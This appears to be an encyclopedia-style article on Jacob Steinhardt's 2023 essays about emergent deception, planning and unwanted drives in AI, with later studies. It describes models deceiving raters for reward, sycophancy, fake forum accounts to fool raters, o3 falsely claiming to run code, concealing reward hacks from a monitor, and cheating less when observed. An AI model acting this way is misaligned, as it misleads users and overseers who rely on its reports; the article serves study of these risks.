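# Jacob Steinhardt's 2023 essays on emergent deception, unwanted drives and the control of AI

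## The essays and their method for predicting new AI behaviour

Jacob Steinhardt is a machine-learning researcher and associate professor at the University of California, Berkeley, where he chaired the committee for Pan's doctoral thesis, *Understanding Misalignment in AI Agents* (2026). He posts essays from his blog, Bounded Regret, to LessWrong, a forum where people debate the risks of advanced AI. Several of his 2023 essays address the problem that AI systems keep acquiring abilities nobody deliberately gave them. Some of those abilities could do harm, so it would be useful to know in advance which ones will appear.

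The central essay is *Emergent Deception and Emergent Optimization*, which Steinhardt posted to LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, on the former on 20 February 2023. In it he proposes two rules for predicting new abilities and applies them to two that worry him, deceiving human supervisors and planning far ahead. *Complex Systems are Hard to Control* (4 April) treats AI as a complex adaptive system, one whose many parts adapt to their environment and to one another. *What will GPT-2030 look like?* (7 June) forecasts the abilities of a language model at the end of the decade. *Intrinsic Drives and Extrinsic Misuse* (31 October) covers harm from systems that developers cannot make behave as they wish and from people who use AI for bad ends. *GPT-2030 and Catastrophic Drives* (10 November) presents four short disaster scenarios.

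### Loss, scaling and reward

During pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) throughout a very large body of text, and the training procedure adjusts the model to give more probability to the token that actually comes next. Training loss measures the remaining error. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, averaged over the text. A model that gives the correct token a 50% chance has a loss of about 0.7 on that token; at 10%, the loss is about 2.3. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes training loss as a measure of how well a raw model compresses the information in text.

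Researchers have found in many experiments that loss falls along a smooth power-law curve as they add parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), training data or computing power. These regularities, called scaling laws, allow a developer to estimate the loss of a much larger model before building it. But the curve doesn't show what the larger model will be able to do. Steinhardt uses "emergence" to mean a qualitative change in what a system does that comes from a quantitative increase in its scale.

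After pretraining, developers usually train the model further with a reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), human raters, or a model of those raters, score the outputs, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Filan (2024), in *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, calls RLHF one of the main ways that companies try to align large language models, and mentions the long-standing difficulty that the models may be smarter than the people giving the feedback. Ratings are also only a stand-in for what the designers want. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system scores well on its reward but fails to do what the designers wanted. This is the harm Steinhardt mostly has in mind in the February essay.

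### The two principles

The first principle is that an ability that would lower training loss will probably appear in later models, even if current ones barely show it. This relies on the scaling laws. If loss keeps falling as models grow, something in the models must cause the fall, and abilities that help predict text are the natural candidates.

Steinhardt tests the method on abilities that models already had. In-context learning means picking up a task from the prompt. For example, a model given three English words with their French translations, then a fourth English word, supplies the French. This ability lowers loss because a model that has identified the kind of text it is processing can better predict what comes next. Steinhardt cites 2022 work by Olsson and colleagues, who linked one form of in-context learning to a bend in the training-loss curve. Arithmetic lowers loss for a simpler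 reason, which is that some training text contains sums, and a model that can add will better predict the digits after the equals sign. Judging whether evidence supports a claim helps in much the same way, since the training data includes evidence-based arguments written by people.

He calls this retrodiction, and it is a fairly easy test to pass. A great many abilities would lower the loss a little, and the principle gives no way to rank them or to predict when each will appear. Naming an ability in advance is harder, and he attempts it in the rest of the February essay.

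Steinhardt admits that the first principle also has trouble explaining chain-of-thought reasoning, in which the user asks a model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. The technique helps only very large models. It makes small ones perform worse, because their mistakes in the intermediate steps carry through to the answer. He therefore adds a second principle, that complex heuristics tend to displace simple ones as models grow and train on more and better data. Answering directly is the simple heuristic here, and reasoning in steps is the complex one.

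In an invented example, a problem has five steps and a small model gets each step right 70% of the time. It completes the whole chain correctly about 17% of the time, so if its direct answers are right 20% of the time, it does better answering directly. A larger model that gets each step right 98% of the time completes the chain correctly about 90% of the time, so it should reason in steps unless its direct answers are even more accurate. Reliability per step may improve gradually between the two models, but at some point the best method still switches from answering directly to reasoning in steps.

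With chain-of-thought, prompt writers made the switch by learning to put the question differently. Steinhardt thinks a similar switch can happen inside a model when a new internal feature becomes more predictive than an old one. His example is a "clean-up" phase that Neel Nanda and colleagues described in 2022. A small network first memorised its training examples in modular arithmetic, then late in training dropped the memorised answers in favour of a general procedure. The internal switch matters more for his later argument because no person has to choose the new heuristic, or even notice it.

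Steinhardt lists several ways both principles can fail. Loss might plateau above zero before the predicted ability becomes useful. Other abilities might account for the whole fall in loss, leaving nothing for the predicted one to add. Some architectures also have hard limits. For example, a transformer (the standard design for language models) with a fixed number of layers cannot carry out a calculation that needs many more sequential steps than it has layers. The second problem seems the most serious for forecasting, because if several abilities can substitute for one another, the principle gives a list of candidates without identifying which of them training will produce.

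### Are the jumps real?

In February 2023, Steinhardt assumed that emergent abilities arrive discontinuously, which made them look hard to predict. Two months later, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) disputed this assumption. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, later named it an Outstanding Paper.

Their argument assumes that loss per token falls smoothly with the number of parameters N, say as (N/c)^α, where c is a positive constant and α is negative. The probability p of getting one token right is then exp(−loss), which rises smoothly towards 1. If a five-token answer gets credit only when every token is correct, accuracy is roughly p⁵, treating the tokens as independent. As p goes from 50% to 90%, accuracy goes from 3% to 59%, and on a graph against model size this can look like an ability appearing suddenly. The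 expected number of wrong tokens is 5(1 − p), which falls smoothly from 2.5 to 0.5 over the same range.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this by asking four models from the GPT-3 family, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. For longer answers, exact-match accuracy rose sharply as the models got larger. When they rescored the same outputs by the number of tokens that needed correcting, the improvement was gradual. They also generated more test questions and found that even the small models beat chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, two all-or-nothing measures accounted for more than 92% of the emergent abilities that other researchers had reported. They also produced apparent emergence in image models, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a harsh enough measure.

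This is a good argument against inferring a sudden internal change from a sudden rise in a test score, but it does less damage to Steinhardt's method than it might seem to. The first principle already assumes a smooth loss curve, and if the underlying ability is smooth too, a forecaster with the right measure can predict it earlier. Under the second principle, a gradual change in reliability can produce an abrupt change in behaviour, as the chain-of-thought example illustrates. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), a review of the dispute, points out that the choice of metric is partly a judgement about what counts as mastering a task. For example, a researcher can count four correct digits out of five as progress, but an accountant needs all five.

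Other researchers doubt that smoother scoring removes every jump. Quanta Magazine reported at the time that some scientists thought the paper had not fully dispelled the idea of emergence. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists modular arithmetic and French–English translation among the tasks where jumps remain. It also criticises the statistic behind part of the BIG-Bench analysis, which divides a model family's total improvement by the median step between neighbouring sizes. For four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the statistic is 8.5, which is below the cut-off for emergence, although most people would call the last step a jump.

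The reply most relevant to Steinhardt's essays is *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), by Du, Zeng and colleagues. They trained more than 30 models, from 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and plotted performance against pretraining loss instead of model size. Models with equal loss did about equally well on 12 benchmarks, regardless of size. On eight of these, scores rose from the start as loss fell. On the other four (two sets of exam questions and two of mathematical word problems), models did no better than guessing until loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve.

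The threshold remained when Du and colleagues changed the metric. For the examination questions, they also measured the probability that a model gave to the correct option, a continuous quantity, and it too stayed flat and then rose. Another continuous measure, the Brier score (a squared-error measure of probability forecasts), improved somewhat before the threshold. They argued that such improvement need not mean progress on the task, but a defender of the mirage view could reasonably dispute this.

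The result partly supports the first principle, because it suggests that abilities depend on loss rather than model size. But someone studying only models with a loss above the threshold would see a flat line and learn nothing about what lay just below it, as Du and colleagues also conclude. Knowing that an ability would lower the loss therefore helps predict which abilities will appear, but helps much less in predicting when. The threshold of 2.2 is specific to their data and their way of splitting text into tokens, so nobody can apply it to another company's models.

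*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained small models to add numbers, repeating the training with different random seeds (the arbitrary numbers that set a model's starting point). It scored each model by its worst loss on any single token. Although this measure is continuous, the scores fell into separate clusters. Two models of the same size and training recipe can therefore end up with quite different abilities by chance, and a trend line drawn through one model at each size may mislead. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous breaks in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary. This is evidence of a real reorganisation, but only in small models, and a change in vocabulary is very different from a dangerous skill.

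*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sensibly proposes that a claim of emergence is stronger if it holds when the metric, the test subset and the prompt are changed, and if a known internal mechanism explains it. Few of the claimed cases have met all four conditions.

### Loss as the signal to watch

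If the first principle is right, loss is the measure to track. OpenAI's chief scientist similarly argued in November 2026 that developers should compare models by perplexity, which is loss in another form, and published OpenAI's own record on that measure (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis of those figures for the independent evaluator METR, found that loss on a fixed sample of OpenAI's code had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the data as support for that title, so Steinhardt's first caveat does not yet apply. The cause of the acceleration is less clear, but gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform* on LessWrong, suggested that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining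 for two years and then applied the accumulated research all at once.

The same record shows a gap in the principle, since anyone tracking only pretraining loss would have missed some gains in capability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and attributes nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 to training after pretraining and to reasoning models. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives a cleaner comparison. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly equal pretraining losses but capability scores of 127 and 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

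Steinhardt's reasoning can extend to reinforcement learning, since behaviour that earns reward should spread there much as behaviour that lowers loss spreads under pretraining. His argument about deception relies on this. The smooth curve that made the first principle attractive doesn't carry over as easily. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk whom Mowshowitz quotes, objects that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. The objection is fair and applies to Steinhardt too, because his principles predict kinds of behaviour but not the level of loss at which they will appear.

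### Reception

LessWrong readers didn't argue much about these essays. GreaterWrong, an alternative interface to the forum, lists Steinhardt's posts with their points from readers' votes, which roughly indicate attention but are less reliable as a sign of agreement. In a copy of the list whose newest post dates from March 2025, the February essay had 64 points and no comments, the April essay 42 points and 5 comments, the October essay 40 points and no comments, and the November scenarios 50 points and 5 comments. *What will GPT-2030 look like?* had 185 points and 43 comments, far more than the essay that contains the method. Its forecast includes dates and quantities, which gave readers more to argue with.

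The February essay was one of the readings for the governance course of AI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory programme on the risks of AI. TYPE III AUDIO, a narration service, recorded it.

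## Deception as a way to earn reward

In the February essay, Steinhardt defines deception as fooling or manipulating a supervisor instead of doing the intended task, because this earns equal or better reward. He has in mind models trained on human feedback, where the supervisor is a person rating summaries, answers or advice. The definition requires only that the behaviour misleads the supervisor and that this helps the score; it doesn't mention intent.

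A model that gives a wrong date because its training data contained the wrong date has made an honest error. Under Steinhardt's definition, the same answer counts as deception if raters cannot check dates and training has favoured confident dates over admissions of ignorance. Lying in the ordinary sense requires the speaker to know the truth and to want the listener to believe something else. Steinhardt's definition does not require either, so it covers both lies told to a rater for reward and habits that few people would call lies, such as hedging on a question with a clear answer.

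*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes a narrower idea, deceptive alignment. In this scenario, a trained model searches for ways to achieve a goal that differs from the one its developers are training for. The model comes to represent the training objective and learns that training will modify it if it scores poorly. It therefore behaves well in training to protect its own goal, and may stop once training ends. Steinhardt worked through a version of this in *ML systems will have weird failure modes* (2022). He wrote that he usually starts out sceptical of such thought experiments, but that thinking about emergence removes some but not all of his scepticism. One LessWrong reader objected that the argument seemed to need self-awareness or malevolence to arise in training and gave no reason to expect that.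 The 2023 definition avoids this dispute because it does not require a hidden goal, and the misleading behaviour earns its reward during training.

Steinhardt thought simple forms of deception were already visible. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model tuned to follow instructions, often began its answers with some variant of "There is no single right answer to this question" even when there was one. An Anthropic assistant told users it had no opinions on subjective matters, but firmly rejected the suggestion that people with mental illness are crazy. ChatGPT often claimed not to know things that it did know. In one conversation it first said that tequila had a relatively high sugar content, then denied having suggested that it contains sugar.

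Steinhardt suggests plausible incentives for these behaviours. Raters might mark down an answer that contradicts their beliefs more than one that hedges, and they might prefer a model that "revises" an earlier statement to one that admits a mistake. But a transcript can't show why a model produced a sentence. The tequila denial might be ordinary confusion, and Steinhardt concedes in a footnote that human annotators may have written some of the stock phrases. To establish deception in his sense, a researcher has to change the reward and see whether the misleading behaviour changes too.

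### Data, dialogue and scope of action

Steinhardt expected deception to increase, partly because developers would have more data. He argues that pretraining text teaches a lot about politeness, truth and flattery but less about outright deception, such as working out what a person already knows or which sources they are likely to check. He concedes in a footnote that the Pile, a widely used training collection, includes the Enron emails. A model with few human ratings to learn from falls back on the habits in its pretraining text, but with many ratings it can learn what raters believe and what they tend to miss. The claim about pretraining text is probably the weakest part of his case, because novels and court reports describe deception in detail, but his point about raters' blind spots doesn't depend on it.

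Longer dialogues would also help a model deceive, because it can infer the user's politics, background, fears and desires and adapt its answers to them. In a short exchange, it can use only what works on the average person.

The third trend is a wider scope of action. A model that only answers questions can omit facts, state falsehoods or flatter the user, but it cannot alter the evidence a rater will look at. Steinhardt imagines a model that is rewarded for agreeing with the rater and for citing outside sources. If the rater's belief is wrong, no honest source will support it. A model with internet access could create fake accounts (sockpuppets), use them to post the wrong answer on a web forum, and link to the post. Scott Emmons, whom Filan interviewed about problems with RLHF, uses the term "deceptive inflation" for the general failure in which a system makes its work look better to the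 rater than it is.

### The 91% threshold

By stark deception Steinhardt means behaviour that nobody who noticed it could put down to a mistake or to general agreeableness. The fake accounts qualify, but flattery doesn't. Raters who catch stark deception will probably penalise it heavily, so it pays only if they almost never catch it. In his invented example, ratings run from 1 to 7. Good honest work scores 6, deception that the rater misses scores 6.5, and deception that the rater catches scores 1. If p is the chance of escaping detection, deception has the higher expected score only when

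p × 6.5 + (1 − p) × 1 > 6.

This simplifies to 5.5p > 5, so p must exceed about 91%. The threshold is high because deception gains half a point if it succeeds and loses five if it fails.

If caught deception scores 4 instead of 1, the condition becomes 2.5p > 2 and the threshold falls to 80%. Lenient raters would therefore face deception earlier, from less skilled models, and would catch about one attempt in five when it first became worthwhile. Harsher penalties would delay deception but make the first cases harder to notice, because severe raters would catch only about one in eleven.

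Steinhardt keeps the score for honest work at 6, but the threshold is just as sensitive to that number. If a task is too hard for the model and its honest attempts score 3, deception has the higher expected reward once p exceeds 36%. We should therefore expect deception first on tasks that a model cannot do, or cannot do with the information it has.

The calculation suggests that deception would appear suddenly. A model that could escape detection 90% of the time would never try, and one that could do so 92% of the time always would. Developers might find no stark deception in one model and a great deal in a slightly better successor. Steinhardt qualifies this, because the chance of success varies from one input to another and a model would deceive only where the chance was high enough. If the chances are spread evenly over a range of 20 percentage points, no input passes the threshold when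 the average is 75%, but a fifth do at 85% and almost half at 90%. The increase is then steep rather than instant, and it still follows a long stretch with no deception.

### Do models maximise reward?

The calculation treats the model as if it compared expected scores and chose the higher. Two months before Steinhardt's essay, Ringer (2022) objected to this way of talking in *Models Don't "Get Reward"*, restating an argument from *Reward is not the optimization target*. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the model acts, a separate procedure scores the actions, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring actions more likely, but the model never receives the score. Ringer compares this to breeding from the dogs that sit on command, rather than giving a dog a biscuit for sitting.

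Steinhardt's example is CoinRun, a video game in which researchers always placed the coin at the right-hand end during training. When they moved the coin, the agent still ran to the right. Training had favoured going right as much as going to the coin, and nothing in it required the agent to make either the coin or the reward its goal.

Ringer doesn't rule out deception, but he splits the usual story about it into two. In the first, people approve of misleading answers that they would reject if they knew more, and training makes such answers more common. In the second, training produces a model with an internal goal that closely tracks human approval, and the model deceives to achieve it. Steinhardt's definition of deception requires only the first story, but a sudden onset seems to require something closer to the second. At a 92% success rate, deception earns an average of 6.06 points, compared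 with 6 for honesty. Human ratings vary by far more than this difference, so a training process that only reinforces whatever scored well would shift towards deception slowly, if at all. A model that estimated its own chances of deceiving successfully could switch at once.

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model sometimes produces. An early model that tried stark deception and escaped detection half the time would average 3.75 points, and training would make further attempts rarer. By the time the model was skilled enough to succeed, it might never try, leaving training nothing to reinforce. Deception could still develop in small steps from flattery and exaggeration, which lose little reward when raters catch them, and it would then probably rise gradually. It could also arise because the model reasons explicitly about whether anyone will notice.

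Researchers still disagree about how likely training is to produce a model that pursues its own score. One reason to expect such a model, given in Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, is that a single goal that applies in every context may receive more reinforcement than many separate habits. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, which should let researchers test such arguments.

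### Sycophancy and model size

Steinhardt's main evidence in 2023 that misleading behaviour can emerge with scale was *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), by Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic. They gave models a short biography of a user, including the user's opinion on some question, and then asked the models the same question. Large models tended to agree with the user, a behaviour called sycophancy. It was absent in models below about 10 billion parameters and grew with size above that. Models of this size also began to give less accurate answers to users who claimed to have less education.

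The amount of RLHF a model had received barely affected the results, and even models with no RLHF were sycophantic. In February Steinhardt took this to mean that pretraining already encourages models to repeat people's views back to them, perhaps because people online tend to talk to those who agree with them. He added that the result is still puzzling, because people also disagree a lot online.

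It also puzzled nostalgebraist, who ran one of the same question sets on OpenAI's models in *OpenAI API base models are not sycophantic at any size* (2023). The questions had two options, so a model unaffected by the user's opinion would agree with it about half the time. The pretrained models davinci and davinci-002 both agreed about 54% of the time, and a commenter with access to the pretrained version of GPT-4 reported 56.7%. In an earlier run, two models that OpenAI had tuned with human ratings, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, agreed 95% and 93% of the time. Perez suggested that a difference in scoring might explain the discrepancy, but nostalgebraist tried the other method and got similar numbers.

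Steinhardt qualified his claim in a footnote to the October essay. He suggested that Anthropic's models with "zero" RLHF may not have been purely pretrained, because the procedure Perez's team said they followed includes some earlier tuning, such as context distillation and fine-tuning on answers from the programming site Stack Overflow. Context distillation trains a model to behave as if it had just read examples of a helpful assistant. Earlier tuning would fit nostalgebraist's results. But when asked, Perez said that the paper had used no context distillation. His answer does not rule out the Stack Overflow step, so the footnote could still be partly right, but the difference between the two companies' models remains unexplained.

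OpenAI's numbers, if anything, support the argument about reward better than Anthropic's do, because the sycophancy appears in models tuned on human ratings, as Steinhardt's definition would lead us to expect. The pattern isn't consistent, though, since text-davinci-001 had the same type of tuning as text-davinci-002 and agreed only 60% of the time. The onset at 10 billion parameters gives little support to the threshold calculation. Raters don't heavily penalize flattery when they notice it, so the reason for expecting a delay and then a jump doesn't apply.

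### Tests of the incentive to mislead

Steinhardt later co-authored a direct test of the incentive, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). The researchers used RLHF to train one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs, then compared each with its version before RLHF. A reward model trained on human judgements scored the answers, while the programming model was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had found that people mostly check code with a few simple tests.

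The team then hired 35 people, who had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students, who had ten minutes to judge each program. RLHF raised the evaluators' approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but hardly made the outputs more correct. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41% to 65% with a task-specific reward model and from 47% to 70% with a general one. For wrong programs, it rose from 30% to 48%. The question-answering model had learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence more convincingly. The programming model wrote tangled code that passed every test the evaluators tried but failed others. Wen and colleagues also made the kind of change in reward that the definition calls for, training on true correctness instead, and the resulting models misled people far less often.

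However, the result is much less secure than it looks. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found in the code that training had cut the passages from an average of about 5,000 tokens to 482. In roughly 87% of cases, the remaining text was not enough to answer the question. The reward model was never given the passage, so it could score an argument only on whether it sounded good. When they reran the training with the full text, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and the reward hacking disappeared.

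Chandna and colleagues attribute the original effect entirely to the missing text, but when they kept the newer model and put the truncation back, accuracy fell to near chance and the reward hacking did not return. Something else in the setup must have contributed. They also tested only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. The LessWrong version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, includes a reply from Wen's team, who say that truncation is common in practice and that withholding the passage imitates raters who have no time to read it. That is a fair description of some raters, but the original paper presented its setup as standard RLHF and didn't mention either choice.

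I think the experiment shows what happens when honest work scores badly. A model that cannot see the passage has to guess, so training can only make its arguments more persuasive.

 36% is a much easier threshold to pass than 91%.

The incentive also appears in deployed products, as Chandna and colleagues accept. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, after users complained that it flattered them. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, OpenAI blamed overtraining on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions. Some testers had thought the model seemed slightly off, but users in trials liked it, and OpenAI released it.

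In the same month, Transluce, a research non-profit that Steinhardt co-founded, reported on a pre-release version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. Its researchers questioned the model themselves, then used automated agents to hold many more conversations with it. The model often claimed to have run code when it had no tool to do so, and defended the claim when challenged, in one case by saying it had used a laptop outside ChatGPT. Transluce suggested that rewarding correct final answers does little to encourage a model to admit what it cannot do. The findings fit Steinhardt's account, but Transluce did not vary the reward, so they are weaker evidence about the cause than a controlled comparison would be.

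Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) compares an existing training run, in which the scoring had access to the model's written reasoning, with a similar run in which it did not. In the first run, terms associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In the second run, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. Cheng (2026) quotes these figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

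This was a small run and not part of any production model, but the comparison makes it the clearest evidence here that a model can learn concealment from a reward. It also fits Ringer's first story, because some hacks were already silent at the start and training could reinforce that silence without any plan to deceive. The figures compare only the beginning and end of the run, so they cannot show whether the change was sudden. The studies of o3 and of Wen's models cannot show this either, because they did not track stark deception across a range of abilities.

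### Evidence on sudden onset

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment from November 2026 that is the closest thing to a test of the onset of deception. Two successive Anthropic models were given a task with a tempting way to cheat. Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% of runs, and in 53% when told at the start of the prompt that the task was part of a benchmark measuring behaviour. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without that line and 7% with it. It also misdescribed some of its solutions, reporting numbers slightly different from those in its code.

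A model that cheats less when detection seems more likely fits the threshold calculation, and the difference between neighbouring versions is large. But peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison covers only one artificial task. The two versions may also differ in training as well as ability, and the added line may just have reminded the model to behave. A proper test would apply one training recipe at several levels of ability and measure how often the model tries stark deception and how often raters catch it.

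## Optimization, planning and unwanted drives

The other ability that worried Steinhardt in the February essay was optimization. A weak optimizer improves its behaviour through small local changes. A strong one reasons about how to reach a goal and considers a large and diverse set of policies (rules for choosing actions), an ability Steinhardt calls optimization power. He thinks it usually comes from combining a wide range of possible actions with a long time horizon, meaning that the system chooses actions for their distant consequences.

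AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, picks moves for their effect much later in the game, but it can only place stones on a board. An automated stock trader rewarded for long-term profit can affect the world more, since its trades can deprive a firm of capital or start a run on a stock. Without pretraining on text, though, it probably can't plan in a sophisticated way. Codex, an OpenAI model that writes code, is in the middle on both planning and ability to affect the world. A program that returns a running total has to create a variable for the total near the start, so Codex plausibly plans as far ahead as the end of the program, and its output has effects if somebody runs it. Steinhardt's extreme case was a possible future assistant that could use the internet, run code and make long-term plans for its user's success and well-being.

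These two aims can conflict, for example when a rewarding job is also very stressful. The assistant could remove the conflict by encouraging the user a little each time they settle for less, until they accept easier standards of success. The user would object if they noticed, but they might not notice a change spread over months. Designers can change the reward to rule this out, but only if they think of it first, and a system that considers more policies will find more of the ones the designers missed.

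### Experiments on faulty rewards

Steinhardt had already tested part of this idea. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine faulty "proxy" rewards for four simulations (road traffic, a COVID epidemic, blood-glucose control and an Atari game), trained agents on them, and scored the agents on the true reward. They mainly varied the size of the neural network, by a factor of 100 to 10,000. On five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as the networks grew, and on four of those five it fell suddenly.

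In one traffic task, the researchers wanted short commutes but rewarded high average speed. Small networks merged a car onto the highway, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp. The many cars on the highway then never had to brake, so average speed rose even though the passengers on the ramp were stuck.

In most of the tasks the proxy and the true reward were positively correlated, so checking the correlation would have given a designer little warning. However, the count of five depends on what the researchers chose as the true goal. In the glucose task, larger networks reduced the patient's medical risk but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues counted this as misalignment because they had defined the true goal as low cost, though many patients would disagree. The agents were also much smaller and more specialised than language models.

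In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters, because human ratings are expensive. The gold model labelled pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels. They then optimized a language model against each proxy, either with reinforcement learning or with best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

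For best-of-n they fitted the gold score as

R = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the selected answers have moved from the model's original ones. The constants α and β depend on the proxy. The score peaks at d = α/2β and is back where it started at twice that distance. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best choice of n is about 150, and by n = 60,000 a third of the gain has gone. The researchers chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it up to 60,000, so it made a real prediction. For reinforcement learning they fitted R = d(α − β log d), which also rises and then falls.

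In the October essay Steinhardt cites both studies as evidence that reward hacking tends to get worse with scale. This fits Pan's results better than Gao's. Gao and colleagues found that more optimization eventually does harm, but their language model with 6 billion parameters exploited the proxy no more than the one with 1.2 billion. Larger reward models made the problem milder. The two studies don't show whether reward hacking gets better or worse when developers enlarge the model and its reward model together. Gao and colleagues tried only two sizes of language model, and they warned that their smooth curves might not hold for models that could actively manipulate the proxy, which theirs were too weak to do.

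### How predicting text could teach planning

Steinhardt expects that models trained only to predict the next token, to avoid long-term rewards, would plan less than models trained with reinforcement learning but still acquire most of the same machinery. People plan as they write, if only how to finish the paragraph, and when they teach or persuade, their plans extend to effects outside the text. Much text is also about people with plans, and working out what a novel's characters want and will try next helps predict the next chapter. Planning should therefore lower training loss, and it works only if several steps go right, so it fits both of Steinhardt's principles for abilities that appear late.

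A model can represent plans without pursuing any goal of its own, but Steinhardt describes ways it might come to pursue one. RLHF rewards a whole answer instead of a single token, which extends the horizon to one round of dialogue, and the model may adapt what it knows about planning to this longer task. Developers also train models on text selected for its outcome. For example, they generate many chains of reasoning and train the model to predict only those that reach the right answer. Each token then belongs to a text that was kept because it succeeded, so predicting it well may require planning.

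The third route is prompting, which can call up a persona that has goals. When Steinhardt asked OpenAI's text-davinci-003 to act as a manipulative woman who wants Bob's last five dollars, the model laid out a strategy based on pity and guilt. He called the example contrived. A less contrived example is Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023, which tried to convince a user that the year was 2022, suggested that the user's phone was malfunctioning, and accused the user of being unreasonable. The routes extend the horizon by different amounts. One round of dialogue is still short, and a persona's plan lasts only as long as the model keeps up the persona.

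### Evidence of planning inside models

In 2023 Steinhardt had only preliminary evidence that models plan. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) provided better evidence by tracing the internal workings of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it completed the couplet with a line ending in "starving rabbit". Internal features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that led up to "habit". They also inserted the features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems, and the new line ended with the inserted word 70% of the time.

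This is causal evidence of planning by a model whose basic task is to produce one token at a time. But Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, and their method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, tested how planning depends on model size. They counted a model as planning only if its representation of a future word caused it to produce that word and also shaped the words before it. For example, to complete "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant", a model has to anticipate "accountant" to choose "an" over "a". Among five Qwen-3 models, the smallest two always chose "a". The largest, with 14 billion parameters, chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it. It did worse when the researchers switched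 off its features for the planned word, so its success depended on them.

Couplets were harder for the models. The larger ones carried a rhyme forward from the first line but didn't build the second line around it. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that this kind of planning is hard to learn, so models learn it only after exhausting simpler ways to reduce their loss. This is close to what Steinhardt's principles predict. Hanna and Ameisen also suggest that reinforcement learning may add pressure to plan. In pretraining, the model is given the correct next token even when its prediction was wrong, but in reinforcement learning it has to continue from its own mistakes.

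Other recent work also finds mostly short plans. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports circuits in other language models similar to those in Haiku, but *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) finds that signs of planning weaken sharply with distance. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes information that is compatible with a plan from information the model uses to produce its output. Studies that detect only the first kind may overstate how much models plan.

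So planning emerges from text prediction, and it grows with scale in the one model family where researchers have measured this carefully. But planning the end of a line is very different from planning to change someone's standards over several months. These studies also leave out plans that a model writes in its reasoning, and much of the recent evidence on reward hacking comes from models trained to reason in writing.

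### Drives

Steinhardt's October essay defines a drive as a coherent pattern of behaviour that pushes a system or its environment towards some outcome. Other drives can counteract it, as when a chatbot's drive to be helpful conflicts with its drive to avoid harm. An unwanted drive is one that nobody deliberately built in and that leads to an undesirable outcome. A chatbot that invents a fact shows unwanted behaviour. If it then insists that the claim is true and tries to convince a sceptical user, it has an unwanted drive. Steinhardt prefers "drive" to "goal" because a system, like a bull in a china shop, can do a lot of damage without aiming at anything.

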